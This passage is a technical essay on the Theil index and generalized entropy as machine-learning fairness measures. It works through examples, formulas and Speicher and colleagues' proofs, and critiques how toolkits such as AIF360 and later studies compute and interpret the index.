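The accuracy row treats mistakes in either direction as equally bad and reflects the view that no group should suffer more mistakes than another. In the approval row, only the decision matters, whether or not the person deserved it. The two error-rate rows cover only people who share a true label, and show whether the deserving, or the undeserving, fare equally well in every group. The next two rows cover only people who received the same decision, and show whether an approval or a refusal is equally reliable for every group.

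For a group condition, one computes each group's mean benefit and then the between-group part of the index. This accounts for group size, which most earlier measures did not. Suppose 70% of the people who deserve refusal are in group A and 30% are in group B. One classifier wrongly approves 80% of those in A and 60% of those in B, while another wrongly approves 60% in A and 80% in B. The gap in false positive rates is 20 points for both. The between-group part of GE(2) is 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second, because the first does worse on the larger group.

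This gain has a drawback, because an inequality index depends on which outcome one calls good, while a simple difference between two rates doesn't. The calculation gives 1 to people whom the classifier rightly refuses and 0 to those it wrongly approves. One could just as well reverse these values, since the applicants presumably wanted approval. The two index values then become 0.008 and 0.010, so the second classifier is now the more unfair.

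### A formula that needs only two numbers

With the 0, 1, 2 benefit, T has a short closed form. If f is the share of all people who are false positives and v is the share who are false negatives, the mean benefit is m = 1 + f − v.

Since ln(b/m) = ln b − ln m, T is the average of (b/m) ln b minus the average of (b/m) ln m. In the first average only the false positives count, and each adds (2/m) ln 2. The second average is simply ln m, because the ratios b/m average to 1. Therefore

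T = (2 f ln 2)/m − ln m

For C1, f and v are both 0.2, m is 1, and the formula gives 0.4 ln 2 = 0.277, as before. Jin and colleagues express the same quantity in terms of the numbers of false positives and false negatives.

The formula shows that the total index contains nothing beyond the two error shares. It doesn't matter who the errors fall on. It does matter what kind they are:

| Errors, as a share of all people | T | GE(2) |
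|---|---|---|
| 5% false negatives only | 0.051 | 0.026 |
| 5% false positives only | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 5% of each | 0.069 | 0.050 |
| 15% false negatives, 5% false positives | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| 5% false negatives, 15% false positives | 0.094 | 0.079 |

False negatives raise T about three times as much as the same number of false positives. The fourth row is the loan example from earlier, in which the bank wrongly refused 15 applicants and wrongly approved 5. If those two numbers were swapped, the bank would still have been right about 80 people, but T would have been about half as large.

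False negatives raise T more than false positives do, because T is more sensitive to gaps at the bottom, and a false negative lowers a person's benefit from 1 to 0 while a false positive raises it from 1 to 2. If false positives are the only errors, T peaks at 0.060, when they make up 39% of the population. Beyond that point more of them lower T, because a benefit of 2 becomes more common. False negatives alone can raise T without limit, and T is 0.69 when they make up half the population.

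So using the index involves a value judgement about errors, and choosing the parameter a is part of it. When errors are rare, a false negative adds about 2.6 times as much to T as a false positive. For GE(2) the two add the same amount, and for GE(3) a false positive adds twice as much as a false negative. When errors are common, the two no longer add equally to GE(2). In a lecture, Speicher and colleagues compared two classifiers on eleven people. Both make the same numbers of errors in one group. In the other group, where two of the four members deserve approval, one classifier refuses everybody and the other approves everybody. Each makes four errors in all. GE(2) is 0.25 for the classifier that refuses and 0.12 for the one that approves. By the closed form, T is 0.35 and 0.15 respectively.

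For loans, many people would say a false negative is worse than a false positive, at least for the applicant. For a court that decides whom to release, which is worse depends on how one weighs jailing a harmless person against releasing a dangerous one. The index also depends on how the analyst codes the labels. If 1 means "has the disease", missing the disease in 5% of patients gives a T of 0.051. If 1 means "healthy", the same errors are false positives, and T is 0.017.

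### How T replaced GE(2)

Speicher and colleagues used GE(2) in all their experiments, but T became more common through software. In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced an open-source IBM toolkit with more than 71 bias measures, including the new index. They warned that "there is no one best metric relevant for all contexts".

In the documentation of the toolkit, AIF360, the benefit is the prediction minus the label plus one. The general function for the family uses a = 2 by default, but the toolkit also has a separate function for the Theil index and others for its between-group part. One AIF360 tutorial lists the Theil index among just five measures for detecting bias, so users could easily pick it up there.

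*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020), a broad survey of the field, gives T its own entry with the same benefit. Software libraries from Oracle and the financial firm Fidelity also offer it, the latter documented in *About Algorithmic Fairness*. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) uses it as the measure of individual fairness. AIF360's *Getting Started* page more carefully lists the family that includes T under "distributional fairness", separately from measures of whether similar people receive similar treatment.

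Amazon is an exception. AWS's *Generalized entropy (GE)* page describes a tool, now closed to new customers, that uses the same benefit but fixes a at 2. The page wrongly gives the index's range as 0 to 0.5. If 55% of people deserve approval and a classifier refuses everyone, GE(2) is 0.61. This fits the value of nearly 0.6 that Speicher and colleagues found for criminal defendants, about 55% of whom had the favourable label.

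T depends only on the shares of false positives and false negatives, so when errors are rare, a model's accuracy already determines T to within a narrow range. *Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models* (2024) reports the toolkit's Theil index for a language-processing model with an accuracy of 98.14%. With the standard benefit and two possible labels, that accuracy puts T between 0.007 (if all errors are false positives) and 0.019 (if all are false negatives). Where T falls in that range depends only on the mix of errors, which a reader could see more directly from the two shares.

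### When the benefit is simply right or wrong

One way to remove the asymmetry is to give 1 to every correct decision and 0 to every error, as in the accuracy row of the table. In *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026) use these values instead of the 0, 1, 2 scale. They keep GE(2) and list the result as a measure of both individual and group fairness.

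The total is then just accuracy in another form. Call the accuracy A. The mean benefit is also A, so each person with a correct decision has 1/A times the mean and everyone else has zero. A share A of the people contribute (1/A) ln(1/A) each, and so

T = A × (1/A) ln(1/A) = −ln A

For GE(2), the same steps give (1/A − 1)/2. A classifier that is right 80% of the time has a T of 0.223 and a GE(2) of 0.125, regardless of who its mistakes affect. Ranking models by the total reverses their ranking by accuracy, so a study that plots the total against accuracy as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy would be plotting a fixed curve.

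The same is true of every benefit function that uses only 0 and 1. With the approval row, the total T is −ln(approval rate), so it falls whenever a bank approves more people. Only the last row of Speicher's table, which includes a third value, gives a total that depends on two rates instead of one.

The right-or-wrong benefit does add information through the between-group part, since overall accuracy doesn't show how accuracy varies across groups. C1 is right about six of the ten people, including everybody in group X, one of the four in Y and three of the four in Z. Its total T is −ln 0.6 = 0.511. The between-group part is 0.136, or 27% of the total, compared with 9% on the 0, 1, 2 scale. Group Y, which was the best-off group on that scale, is by far the worst-off when the benefit is being classified correctly.

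### Choosing the numbers

Speicher and colleagues presented the benefit values 0, 1 and 2 as an illustration and wrote that the values should depend on the context and the task. In their account, the desirability of an outcome may reflect the person's own preferences or a broader social good, and they conceded that the right values may be hard to determine. On this view, the index does have a value judgement built into it, as critics complain, but any ranking of unfair classifiers needs a judgement about which errors are worse. A benefit function at least makes that judgement explicit, so people can argue about it.

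I think this is right as a defence of the method, but less so as a defence of how people use it. The documentation for AIF360, Fidelity and AWS gives the same formula, so an analyst who calls the function gets its weights by default, probably without having thought about them.

Jin and colleagues offer a more flexible version:

benefit = a(prediction − true label) + c

Here a is a weight, not the parameter of the generalized entropy family. A correct decision is worth c, a false positive c + a and a false negative c − a. Jin and colleagues require a to be positive and c − a to be at least 1, so that even a false negative gives the person a benefit above zero. The original function doesn't meet that condition, because a and c both equal 1 and a false negative is worth 0. The condition makes L usable, since L is undefined if anyone's benefit is zero. Jin and colleagues also advise on how to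 choose a and c so that the index computed on a sample stays close to its value in the whole population.

Because T is scale-invariant, only the ratio of a to c matters. A smaller ratio makes the benefits proportionally closer together and lowers the index. With a = 1 and c = 2, the benefits are 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2, and the T of C1 drops from 0.277 to 0.052 even though its decisions are the same. The two kinds of error also have more similar effects on T, with 5% false negatives giving 0.0075 and 5% false positives giving 0.0050.

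The choice of benefit function can change which of two models looks fairer. Suppose one classifier makes only false negatives, affecting 5% of people, and another makes only false positives, affecting 10%. The first has the higher T on the 0, 1, 2 scale (0.051 against 0.031), but the second has the higher T on the 1, 2, 3 scale (0.0091 against 0.0075). Two published values of T are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same benefit function and the same favourable label.

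## Does a value of zero mean that people or groups are treated equally?

A total Theil index of zero means that every person has the same benefit. If only the between-group part is zero, the groups have the same mean benefit, but people within each group may receive very different benefits.

### When the total index is zero

With the standard benefit, prediction minus label plus one, a whole population can have equal benefits in only three ways. If everyone has a benefit of 1, every decision is correct. If everyone has 2, nobody deserved approval and the classifier approved them all. If everyone has 0, they all deserved approval and the classifier refused them all. The Theil index is zero in the first two cases and undefined in the third, where the mean benefit is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. AWS lists the same results for GE(2). The more flexible benefit function of Jin and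 colleagues gives even a false negative some value, so with that function a classifier that wrongly refuses everyone has an index of zero.

Almost any real population includes both people who deserve approval and people who don't. In such a population, a total Theil index of zero means that the classifier made no mistakes. The between-group part must also be zero, however one draws the groups, because the total is the sum of a within-group part and a between-group part, and neither can be negative.

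What a zero means depends on how benefit is defined. If the benefit is approval, a bank that lends to every applicant has a T of zero, whether or not the applicants can repay. T is also zero whether the shared benefit is high or low. Most fairness criteria have the same limitation. Nearly all of them aim to equalize some benefit, as *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) points out, and this can be done by making some people worse off.

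### When the between-group part is zero

A second classifier, C2, was also applied to the ten people from the earlier example, and its GE(2) was 0.30. Its decisions show that a between-group part of zero can mean little.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | X | X | Y | Y | Y | Y | Z | Z | Z | Z |
| True label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
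| C2's prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Benefit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The mean benefit is 1 in all three groups, so the between-group part is zero. C2 is wrong about both members of group X, refusing the one who deserves approval and approving the one who doesn't, but these errors cancel out in the group's mean. Overall, three people are false positives and three are false negatives, so T is 0.6 ln 2 = 0.416, all of it from inequality within groups.

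| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benefit: total T | 0.277 | 0.416 |
| Standard benefit: between-group part | 0.025 | 0 |
| Benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 0 for an error: total T | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| Same benefit: between-group part | 0.136 | 0.223 |

C1 has the lower total, but C2 has the lower between-group part. If the benefit is defined as a correct decision, C2 is worse on both measures, because it makes no correct decisions for group X and is correct for half the people in each of the other groups.

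The standard benefit has a simple group mean, which explains the cancellation:

group's mean benefit = 1 + approval rate − base rate

The between-group part is therefore zero whenever the difference between the approval rate and the base rate is the same in every group. C2 approves one of two people in X, one of four in Y and three of four in Z. This matches the number who deserve approval in each group, so its between-group part is zero, even though C2 mostly picks the wrong people. C1 approves half of every group, which meets the popular condition of equal approval rates, but its between-group part is above zero because the base rates are 50%, 25% and 75%.

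Error rates can also differ between groups without affecting the between-group part. C2 refuses every deserving person in X and Y but only a third of those in Z, and it approves every undeserving person in X and Z but only a third of those in Y.

Such cancellation can happen in realistic cases. If a lender approves about as many people in each group as would repay, the between-group part will be near zero, however badly the lender chooses them. Changing the benefit function doesn't solve the problem, because the between-group part then misses other differences. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 80% of the people in each of two equally large groups, but all its errors in one group are false negatives and all its errors in the other are false positives. If the benefit is a correct decision, the between-group part is zero. With the standard benefit, the group means are 0.8 and 1.2, so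 the between-group part is 0.020.

### How a bad model can have a low total

The total index is zero only for a perfect classifier (in a mixed population), so one might expect a low value to indicate a nearly perfect one. It doesn't. Here are five classifiers for a population in which 30% of people deserve approval:

| Classifier | Correct decisions | T |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 70% | 0.357 |
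| Approves a random 70% of people | 42% | 0.149 |
| Makes 5% false positives and 5% false negatives | 90% | 0.069 |
| Approves everyone | 30% | 0.040 |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 0 |

Approving everyone is the least accurate policy in the table, yet only the perfect classifier has a lower index. The index for approving everyone is low because 70% of people have a benefit of 2 and the other 30% have 1. Nobody has 0, and most people have the same amount, so benefits are fairly equal. A model with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives would need to be more than 94% accurate to score below 0.040.

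Approving everyone scores better than the 90%-accurate model at any base rate, not just 30%, because false positives alone can never raise T above 0.060.

The same thing happens with real data. Speicher and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on data about criminal defendants. The classifiers classified 65% to 67% of defendants correctly and had a GE(2) between 0.134 and 0.151. Releasing everybody would have been correct for the roughly 55% who did not reoffend, and its GE(2) would have been about 0.06, less than half that of any of the classifiers.

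They also varied how strict the classifiers were, from approving everybody to refusing everybody, for the defendants and for 44,434 people whose incomes the classifiers had to predict. As the classifiers became stricter, their accuracy rose and then fell, but GE(2) kept rising, so inequality was lowest at the lenient end, far from the highest accuracy. Only an imaginary classifier that ranked everyone perfectly had its highest accuracy and its lowest index at the same point.

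### Why the fairest classifier need not be the most accurate

Speicher and colleagues proved three results about this question. One, Proposition 3.1, applies to any set of classifiers that also contains the reverse of each member, meaning the classifier that approves everyone the original refuses and refuses everyone it approves. On a given dataset, some classifier in such a set has an index of zero if and only if some classifier in the set makes no errors.

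A classifier without errors gives everyone a benefit of 1, so its index is zero. Conversely, if the index is zero, everyone has the same benefit. If that benefit is 1, the classifier is perfect. If it is 2, the classifier approved everyone and should have refused them all, so reversing its decisions would make it perfect. Reversing the decisions also works if everyone's benefit is 0, for any index that is defined there.

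Reducing errors does not always reduce inequality when no classifier can be perfect. Suppose that some people look identical to the classifier and that some of them, but fewer than half, deserve approval. Proposition 3.2 shows that there is then a dataset on which the most accurate classifier does not have the lowest index.

The proof is easy to follow with 100 identical-looking people, of whom 30 deserve approval:

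1. The most accurate classifier refuses all of them, which leaves 30 people with a benefit of 0 and 70 with a benefit of 1.
2. Double every benefit, so that 30 people have 0 and 70 have 2. The index doesn't change, because it is scale-invariant.
3. Take one unit from 21 of the people with 2 and give it to 21 of the people with 0. By the transfer principle, inequality falls. Now 9 people have 0, 42 have 1 and 49 have 2.
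4. This is what one would expect from approving each person at random with a probability of 70%. On average, 9 of the 30 deserving people are refused, 49 of the 70 undeserving people are approved and the other 42 decisions are correct.

Approving people by lottery produces less inequality than the most accurate classifier. T falls from 0.357 to 0.149, while accuracy falls from 70% to 42%. The same argument holds for any share below one half. The proof uses only scale invariance, population invariance and the transfer principle, so it applies to both the Gini coefficient and the generalized entropy family.

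There is no limit to how much accuracy the fairest classifier can lose, according to Example A.1 in the same paper, which uses GE(2) and the same kind of identical-looking population. Let p be the share who deserve approval and q the probability of approving each person. As q rises from 0, the index rises until q = (1 − p)(1 − 2p)/(3 − 2p), and then falls. Its minimum must therefore be at q = 0 or q = 1, and approving everyone always gives the lower value. With p = 0.3, GE(2) is 0.214 if the classifier approves nobody, peaks at 0.235 when it approves about 12% of people, and drops to 0.036 when it approves everyone.

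The fairest classifier is then right about a share p of the people, and the most accurate one about a share 1 − p. If only 5% deserve approval, these shares are 5% and 95%, and the ratio of the second to the first grows without bound as p shrinks. T also ranks approving everyone as fairer in this case, with a value of 0.0075 compared with 0.051 for refusing everyone.

Proposition 3.2 proves that fairness and accuracy can conflict, not that they do in every dataset. The conflict also depends on counting an undeserved approval as a benefit of 2. With the right-or-wrong benefit, the fairest classifier is always the most accurate one. On the 1, 2, 3 scale that Jin and colleagues' function allows, the two values in the 5% example are closer, at 0.0031 and 0.0075, but their order doesn't change.

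As a precaution, anyone who uses the index can calculate the value it would have if everyone were approved, which requires only the base rate, and report it next to the model's value.

### Should a larger group count for more?

The between-group part weights groups by size, so it can differ between two classifiers with the same gap in error rates. In the earlier example, the groups make up 70% and 30% of the people who deserve refusal. The first classifier has a false positive rate of 80% for the larger group and 60% for the smaller, and the second has the reverse. The between-group part of T is 0.058 for the first classifier and 0.040 for the second.

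Speicher and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that group sizes also affect accuracy estimates. Among 1,000 people who deserve refusal, the first classifier wrongly approves 740 and the second 660, so it seems reasonable to judge the first more harshly. The weights are also needed for the between-group and within-group parts to add up to the total.

However, the weighting makes the index less sensitive to poor treatment of small minorities. Suppose the benefit is a correct decision, and a model is right about everyone in one group but only half the people in another. If the groups are equally large, the between-group part of T is 0.057. If the badly served group is 1% of the population, it is 0.0015, about 37 times smaller, although the model treats each member of that group just as badly. A developer trying to lower the index would gain almost nothing by improving the model for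 that group.

A wrongful refusal is just as unfair to someone in a small group as to someone in a large one. On this view, a gap between groups compares the chances of one person from each, regardless of group size. One can compute T this way from the group means alone, counting each group once. Both classifiers in the 70/30 example then score 0.057. But this version is no longer a component of total T, so one can't say what share of all inequality it represents.

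The weighted version is right for measuring how much of the inequality among individuals lies between groups. It is poor at detecting discrimination against a small group, for which the groups' own error rates are much more informative.

### Which Theil index does the software compute?

AIF360, the IBM toolkit that helped to make T popular, offers three functions with similar names:

| Function | What it compares |
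|---|---|
| theil_index | All individuals, with no use of groups |
| between_group_theil_index | The mean benefits of two groups, "privileged" and "unprivileged" |
| between_all_groups_theil_index | The mean benefits of every combination of the protected attributes in the data |

If a dataset records sex and race, each as two categories, the third function compares four groups. When the second function compares the two sexes, the third can't give a lower value than the second, because its four groups are subdivisions of those two.

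The function theil_index ignores group membership. Analysts can easily mistake it for a group measure because they usually name the privileged and unprivileged groups when setting up the calculation, and most of the other well-known measures in the toolkit compare those groups. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10 people in a population of 100 women and 100 men. The function theil_index returns 0.051 whether all 10 are women or five are women and five are men. The function between_group_theil_index returns 0.0014 in the first case and 0 in the second.

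AIF360 also has a version of theil_index for scikit-learn users. According to its documentation, this version takes only a list of benefits, so it has no input for group membership. The corresponding function for the between-group part does take a protected attribute, but its default is a = 2, so it returns GE(2) unless the analyst sets a to 1.

*Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2023) tests whether giving more weight to some training cases makes five types of classifier fairer by race and by sex. It mistakenly says that the Theil index "measures both the group and individual fairness", but the formula it gives is for the total index, which does not take groups into account. It also advises readers to look for a low absolute value, as they would with a difference between two groups, although T is never negative.

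They reported that reweighting eliminated the bias of one classifier, a decision tree, according to the Theil index and two measures that compare error rates across groups, but two measures that compare approval rates still showed bias. A classifier that makes no errors would produce the same pattern, because T would be zero and error rates would be equal, but approval rates would differ as much as the base rates do. Decision trees can memorise the cases they learn from, so a reader should check whether the tree was right about nearly everyone before crediting the reweighting.

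The wording probably comes from the toolkit, whose documentation describes generalized entropy as a "unified individual and group fairness measure". Fidelity repeats the phrase. The description is true of the generalized entropy family, since one can split the total into parts, but not of the total alone. AWS is clearer, and notes that its metric doesn't depend on whether a group is favoured or disfavoured.

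Product manuals make the confusion worse. HCL Software's *Fairness Metrics* lists the Theil index alongside two comparisons of approval rates as a check for bias in a dataset, and describes zero as "perfect fairness". The index can't check a dataset alone when it uses the standard benefit, because that benefit is calculated from a model's predictions. Using the recorded labels as the predictions would give everyone a benefit of 1, so the index would be zero however biased the records were. Another HCL Software manual states that the index is always greater than zero and, in the next sentence, that it should ideally be zero.

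The *Theil Index* manual page for fairo, a small software library, defines the index over groups, with n as the number of groups. This version can't measure inequality within groups, because group averages contain no information about it, but the page says that it does.

### Zeros and errors in the code

A false negative has a benefit of 0, and a computer can't evaluate 0 × ln 0. AIF360 version 0.2.3 avoids this by moving the benefit b inside the logarithm as an exponent, so that b ln(b/m) becomes ln((b/m)ᵇ). Since the code treats 0 to the power 0 as 1, and ln 1 is 0, each false negative contributes zero, which is the correct limit.

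The same version has a mistake in the formula for L, the case a = 0. It divides by the mean benefit one extra time. For two approved people, only one of whom deserved it, the benefits are 1 and 2 and L is 0.059, but the code returns 0.039. The mistake doesn't change the result when the mean benefit is 1 or when there are any false negatives, which make L infinite anyway. It mainly affects the between-group part, because group means are rarely zero. The current AIF360 documentation gives the correct formula, but so did the documentation of version 0.2.3, whose code was wrong. Anyone who needs L should therefore test the function on a small example first.

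A less obvious problem in version 0.2.3 affects between-group comparisons when some people belong to neither the privileged nor the unprivileged group. The code gives everyone a value of 0, then replaces it with the mean benefit of the person's group, so people outside both groups keep the 0. Suppose an analyst compares White and Black applicants, who each make up 45% of the data and have a mean benefit of 1, and leaves the other 10% in the dataset. The between-group part should be zero, but the code returns 0.105. Removing the other applicants beforehand avoids this.

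The toolkit has also corrected its coefficient of variation, which should be the square root of 2 × GE(2). Up to version 0.4.0, the AIF360 documentation gave it as 2 times the square root of GE(2), which is 41% too high. For C1, with a GE(2) of 0.20, the correct value is 0.63 and the old formula gives 0.89. The release notes for version 0.5.0 list the correction (AIF360, 2022). The old values still rank models correctly because they are all too high by the same factor, but they are comparable with values from later versions only after being divided by √2.

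## What happens to the index when models are trained to be fair?

Most methods for making a classifier fairer try to close a gap between groups, such as a difference in approval rates or error rates. With the standard benefit, T depends only on the overall shares of false positives and false negatives, so closing a gap can raise T, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Suppose a bank assesses 100 men and 100 women. Its classifier makes no errors about the men but wrongly refuses 20 of the women. Here are two ways to give both groups the same mean benefit:

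| | Errors about men | Errors about women | Accuracy | Between-group part | Total T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | none | 20 false negatives | 90% | 0.006 | 0.105 |
| Approve more women | none | 11 false negatives, 11 false positives | 89% | 0 | 0.076 |
| Refuse more men | 20 false negatives | 20 false negatives | 80% | 0 | 0.223 |

Approving more women lowers the total even though the classifier makes two more errors, because half the errors are now false positives, which add less to T than false negatives do. Refusing more men doubles the total without helping any women.

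Fairness methods can narrow gaps between groups by helping the disadvantaged group, harming the advantaged group, or both. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that existing methods greatly increased the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and greatly reduced the advantaged group's rate in 31.3% to 62.5%. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested a method that adjusts decision thresholds after training, in models for patients on medication for opioid addiction. The method sometimes narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White patients by raising the rate for White patients, and in some cases the rate rose for both groups.

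### When closing the gap must raise the total

Speicher and colleagues proved that, under one condition, minimizing the between-group part of the index raises the total. Their Proposition 3.3 compares two classifiers from among all those that reach some minimum accuracy. X has the lowest total index, with ties broken by the lowest between-group part, and Y has the lowest between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, Y has both a larger within-group part and a larger total than X.

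The proof takes three steps:

1. No classifier has a lower between-group part than Y, so if the two differ, Y's is lower than X's.
2. If Y's total were no higher than X's, Y would also have the lowest total, and with a lower between-group part it would have won the tie. So Y's total must be higher.
3. The total is the sum of the two parts. Y has a lower between-group part but a higher total, so its within-group part must be higher.

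The argument relies only on the index being the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part, so it holds for every index in the generalized entropy family. With the two classifiers for ten people, for example, a developer who looked only at the between-group part would choose C2 over C1, and the total index would rise from 0.277 to 0.416.

This is close to true by definition, because a model chosen for its low total will have a lower total than a model chosen for something else. The proposition compares the fair model with X, but developers usually start from the most accurate model they can train, and the proof doesn't rule out a fairness method that lowers that model's total. In the bank example, approving more women gives the lowest total of the three options and a between-group part of zero, so the condition doesn't hold and there is no conflict. Experiments are needed to find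 out whether the total rises in practice.

### The 2018 experiments

Speicher and colleagues' income dataset, Adult, comes from a census, and the task is to predict from 11 features who earns more than $50,000 a year. The news organisation ProPublica gathered the defendants' records to examine COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, and the task is to predict from five features who will commit another crime within two years. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest on a random 70% of each dataset, tested them on the remaining 30%, and averaged GE(2) and accuracy over ten random splits.

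As the classifiers refused more people, the total index rose steadily, but the between-group part for groups formed by sex and race moved up and down. On the Adult dataset, the between-group part started above zero, fell almost to zero when the classifiers refused about 20% of people, rose until they refused around 50%, fell again, and was highest when they refused everyone.

The between-group part is near zero when the approval rate minus the base rate is about the same in every group, which can happen at more than one threshold. If everyone is approved or everyone is refused, all groups have the same approval rate, so the gaps between their mean benefits equal the gaps between their base rates. But the overall mean benefit on Adult is about 1.75 when everyone is approved and 0.75 when everyone is refused. GE(2) divides the gaps by the overall mean and squares the result, so the between-group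 part is about 5.4 times larger when everyone is refused.

Accuracy and group equality didn't always conflict. On Adult, the classifiers were most accurate when they refused about 80% of people, and the between-group part of the index was also among its lowest at that rate. This did not hold for the defendants, but there the three classifiers had similar accuracies and totals, and the random forest had a clearly smaller between-group share for some groupings, such as by sex. A developer could therefore have narrowed that gap with almost no loss of accuracy by choosing a different type of classifier.

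The most direct test of the proposition used a training method that Zafar, one of the paper's authors, had published with others in 2017. The method limits the covariance between a person's race and how far on the wrong side of the decision boundary the model puts them, to equalise false negative rates. The researchers trained 21 logistic regressions on the defendants' data, varying the limit from none to the tightest possible, and compared White defendants with everyone else.

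As the limit tightened, the between-group part fell and the within-group part for White defendants rose almost continuously. The total rose as the limit went from 80% to 60% of its original value, and at some settings it was higher than without any limit. Inequality within a group depends only on that group's own error shares, so White defendants probably received more errors, or more false negatives in place of false positives.

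This is evidence that the total can rise when one starts from an ordinary model, which the proposition doesn't show. But it comes from one dataset, one type of classifier and one fairness method, and the total rose over only part of the range. The method also targets false negative rates, which are not what the between-group part measures. Jin and colleagues proved that equal false positive and false negative rates guarantee a between-group part of zero if the groups have the same base rate. If the base rates are instead 50% and 25%, and in both groups the classifier wrongly refuses 20% of deserving people and wrongly approves 10% of the others, the between-group part of T is small but not zero, at about 0.0007 for groups of equal size.

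### Training with a cap on the index

Jin and colleagues made the total index a training target. They seek the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose GE(a) is no higher than a chosen cap. They calculate the index with their own, more flexible benefit function.

A classifier that meets the cap on the training data might break it on new data, so they proved bounds on how far the index in a random sample can be from the index in the whole population. The bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, and it is tighter for low values of the family's parameter and for benefits that are proportionally close together. They add that when benefits are too close together, the index is so small that unfairness is hard to detect.

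The simpler bound is very loose. With benefits of 1, 2 and 3, a sample of 10,000 people and 95% confidence, it puts the sample's T within 0.19 of the true value, but T cannot exceed 0.15 with those benefits, so the bound rules nothing out. A million people would reduce the margin to 0.019. The real difference is usually much smaller, since 10,000 people are enough to estimate each error share to within about one percentage point. The bound also applies only to a classifier chosen before anyone looked at the sample, because one that had memorised the sample would have an index of zero there, however badly it did elsewhere. A second bound covers classifiers chosen using the data. It includes a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is, and it becomes tighter as the classifier's error falls.

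The training algorithm is a game between two players. One player picks the classifier that minimises

error + λ × (index − cap)

where λ is the price of exceeding the cap. The other player sets λ to either zero or a fixed maximum, and becomes more likely to choose the maximum when recent classifiers have broken the cap. After many rounds, the algorithm outputs a lottery over all the classifiers picked along the way. The theory guarantees that the lottery's error on the training data is close to the lowest possible and that its index exceeds the cap only slightly. At the settings in the experiments, "slightly" means up to 0.05, which is a third of the largest T possible with benefits of 5, 10 and 15, one of the scales they used.

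They tested the algorithm on Adult, the defendants' data, law students' bar exam results and the Dutch census. For each dataset they trained one logistic regression and let the algorithm choose among 201 thresholds, so the cap could change the threshold but not how the model ranked people. Tighter caps lowered the index and raised the error.

A tight cap would probably work mostly by approving more people. With benefits of 3, 8 and 13 (another of their scales) and a base rate of 25%, approving everyone gives a T of 0.018. A classifier that is right about 85% of people, with 10% false negatives and 5% false positives, has a T of 0.035. Any cap between those two values would rule out this classifier but allow approving everyone.

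Capping the total had no consistent effect on the gaps between groups. As the cap tightened, the between-group part rose on one of the two main datasets and fell on the other. The gap in false negative rates widened between men and women on Adult but narrowed between White and Black defendants. On all the datasets, the minority group had more false negatives and fewer false positives, relative to its base rate, than the majority. A method that reduces either the total or the gaps between groups may therefore increase the other.

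### Later tests of fairness methods

Hastings Blow and colleagues provide the most useful later data because they report T for several models before and after the same treatment. They weight each training case according to its group and label so that, after weighting, favourable labels are equally common in every group. They tested this method on both Adult and the defendants' data.

Some of their results are unusable. After reweighting, the decision trees made no errors at all on either dataset, having had a balanced accuracy of 66% to 74% before. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people who deserve approval and for people who don't.) The test probably included cases that the trees had learned from. Several values of T for another classifier, k-nearest neighbours, are negative, which is impossible, and one logistic regression has the same fairness results as that classifier.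 Leaving these out, eleven comparisons remain. Here are five of them:

| Data and classifier | Gap in approval rates, points | Balanced accuracy | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex, logistic regression | 36 → 7 | 74.4% → 71.3% | 0.113 → 0.140 |
| Adult, sex, random forest | 38 → 14 | 74.7% → 72.7% | 0.107 → 0.107 |
| Adult, race, naive Bayes | 30 → 11 | 74.2% → 74.3% | 0.111 → 0.106 |
| Defendants, race, logistic regression | 25 → 5, reversed | 67.7% → 63.4% | 0.177 → 0.226 |
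| Defendants, sex, random forest | 38 → 16 | 64.3% → 65.9% | 0.300 → 0.278 |

The gap in approval rates narrowed in all eleven cases, though in one it mostly changed direction. The Theil index, T, rose in four, fell in six and barely moved in one, so shrinking a group gap doesn't reliably raise or lower T. T tends to move in the opposite direction from accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell in all four cases where T rose, and T fell in all three cases where balanced accuracy improved.

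The January 2026 study by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues seems to show a better result. They build a graph that links similar people, or members of the same group, and smooth a logistic regression's scores so that linked people get similar ones. They report that every version of the method improved generalized entropy. With their right-or-wrong benefit, GE(2) should be (1/A − 1)/2, where A is the accuracy.

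An ordinary logistic regression classified 79.3% of 1,000 German loan applicants correctly, which gives a Theil index of 0.13. The study reports 1.92, which is the value if errors are given a benefit of 1 and correct decisions 0. With the benefits reversed, a lower index means more errors, so the reported improvement is a loss of accuracy.

Recalculating from the accuracies reverses the conclusion. Linking each applicant to similar ones cut the approval gap between age groups in the German data from 26 points to 13, but raised GE(2) from 0.131 to 0.144. On Adult, linking people through their groups cut the gap between men and women from 6.6 points to 1.7, but raised GE(2) from 0.121 to 0.181. However, the Adult model was 73.4% accurate, slightly below the roughly 75% it would get by refusing everyone.

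In *Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models*, T is the largest of the bias measures for a model that sorts photographs of faces into four age groups. Adjusting the input data lowered T from 0.586 to 0.471 and left accuracy at about 71%. A method that equalises error rates after training raised T to 0.631 and cut accuracy to 18%. These values are hard to interpret. With two labels and the standard benefit, a model that is right 70.5% of the time can't have a T above 0.35, so the index must use another way of scoring the four age groups, and it isn't obvious which group would count as favourable.

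### Is a higher total a reason to leave the gap alone?

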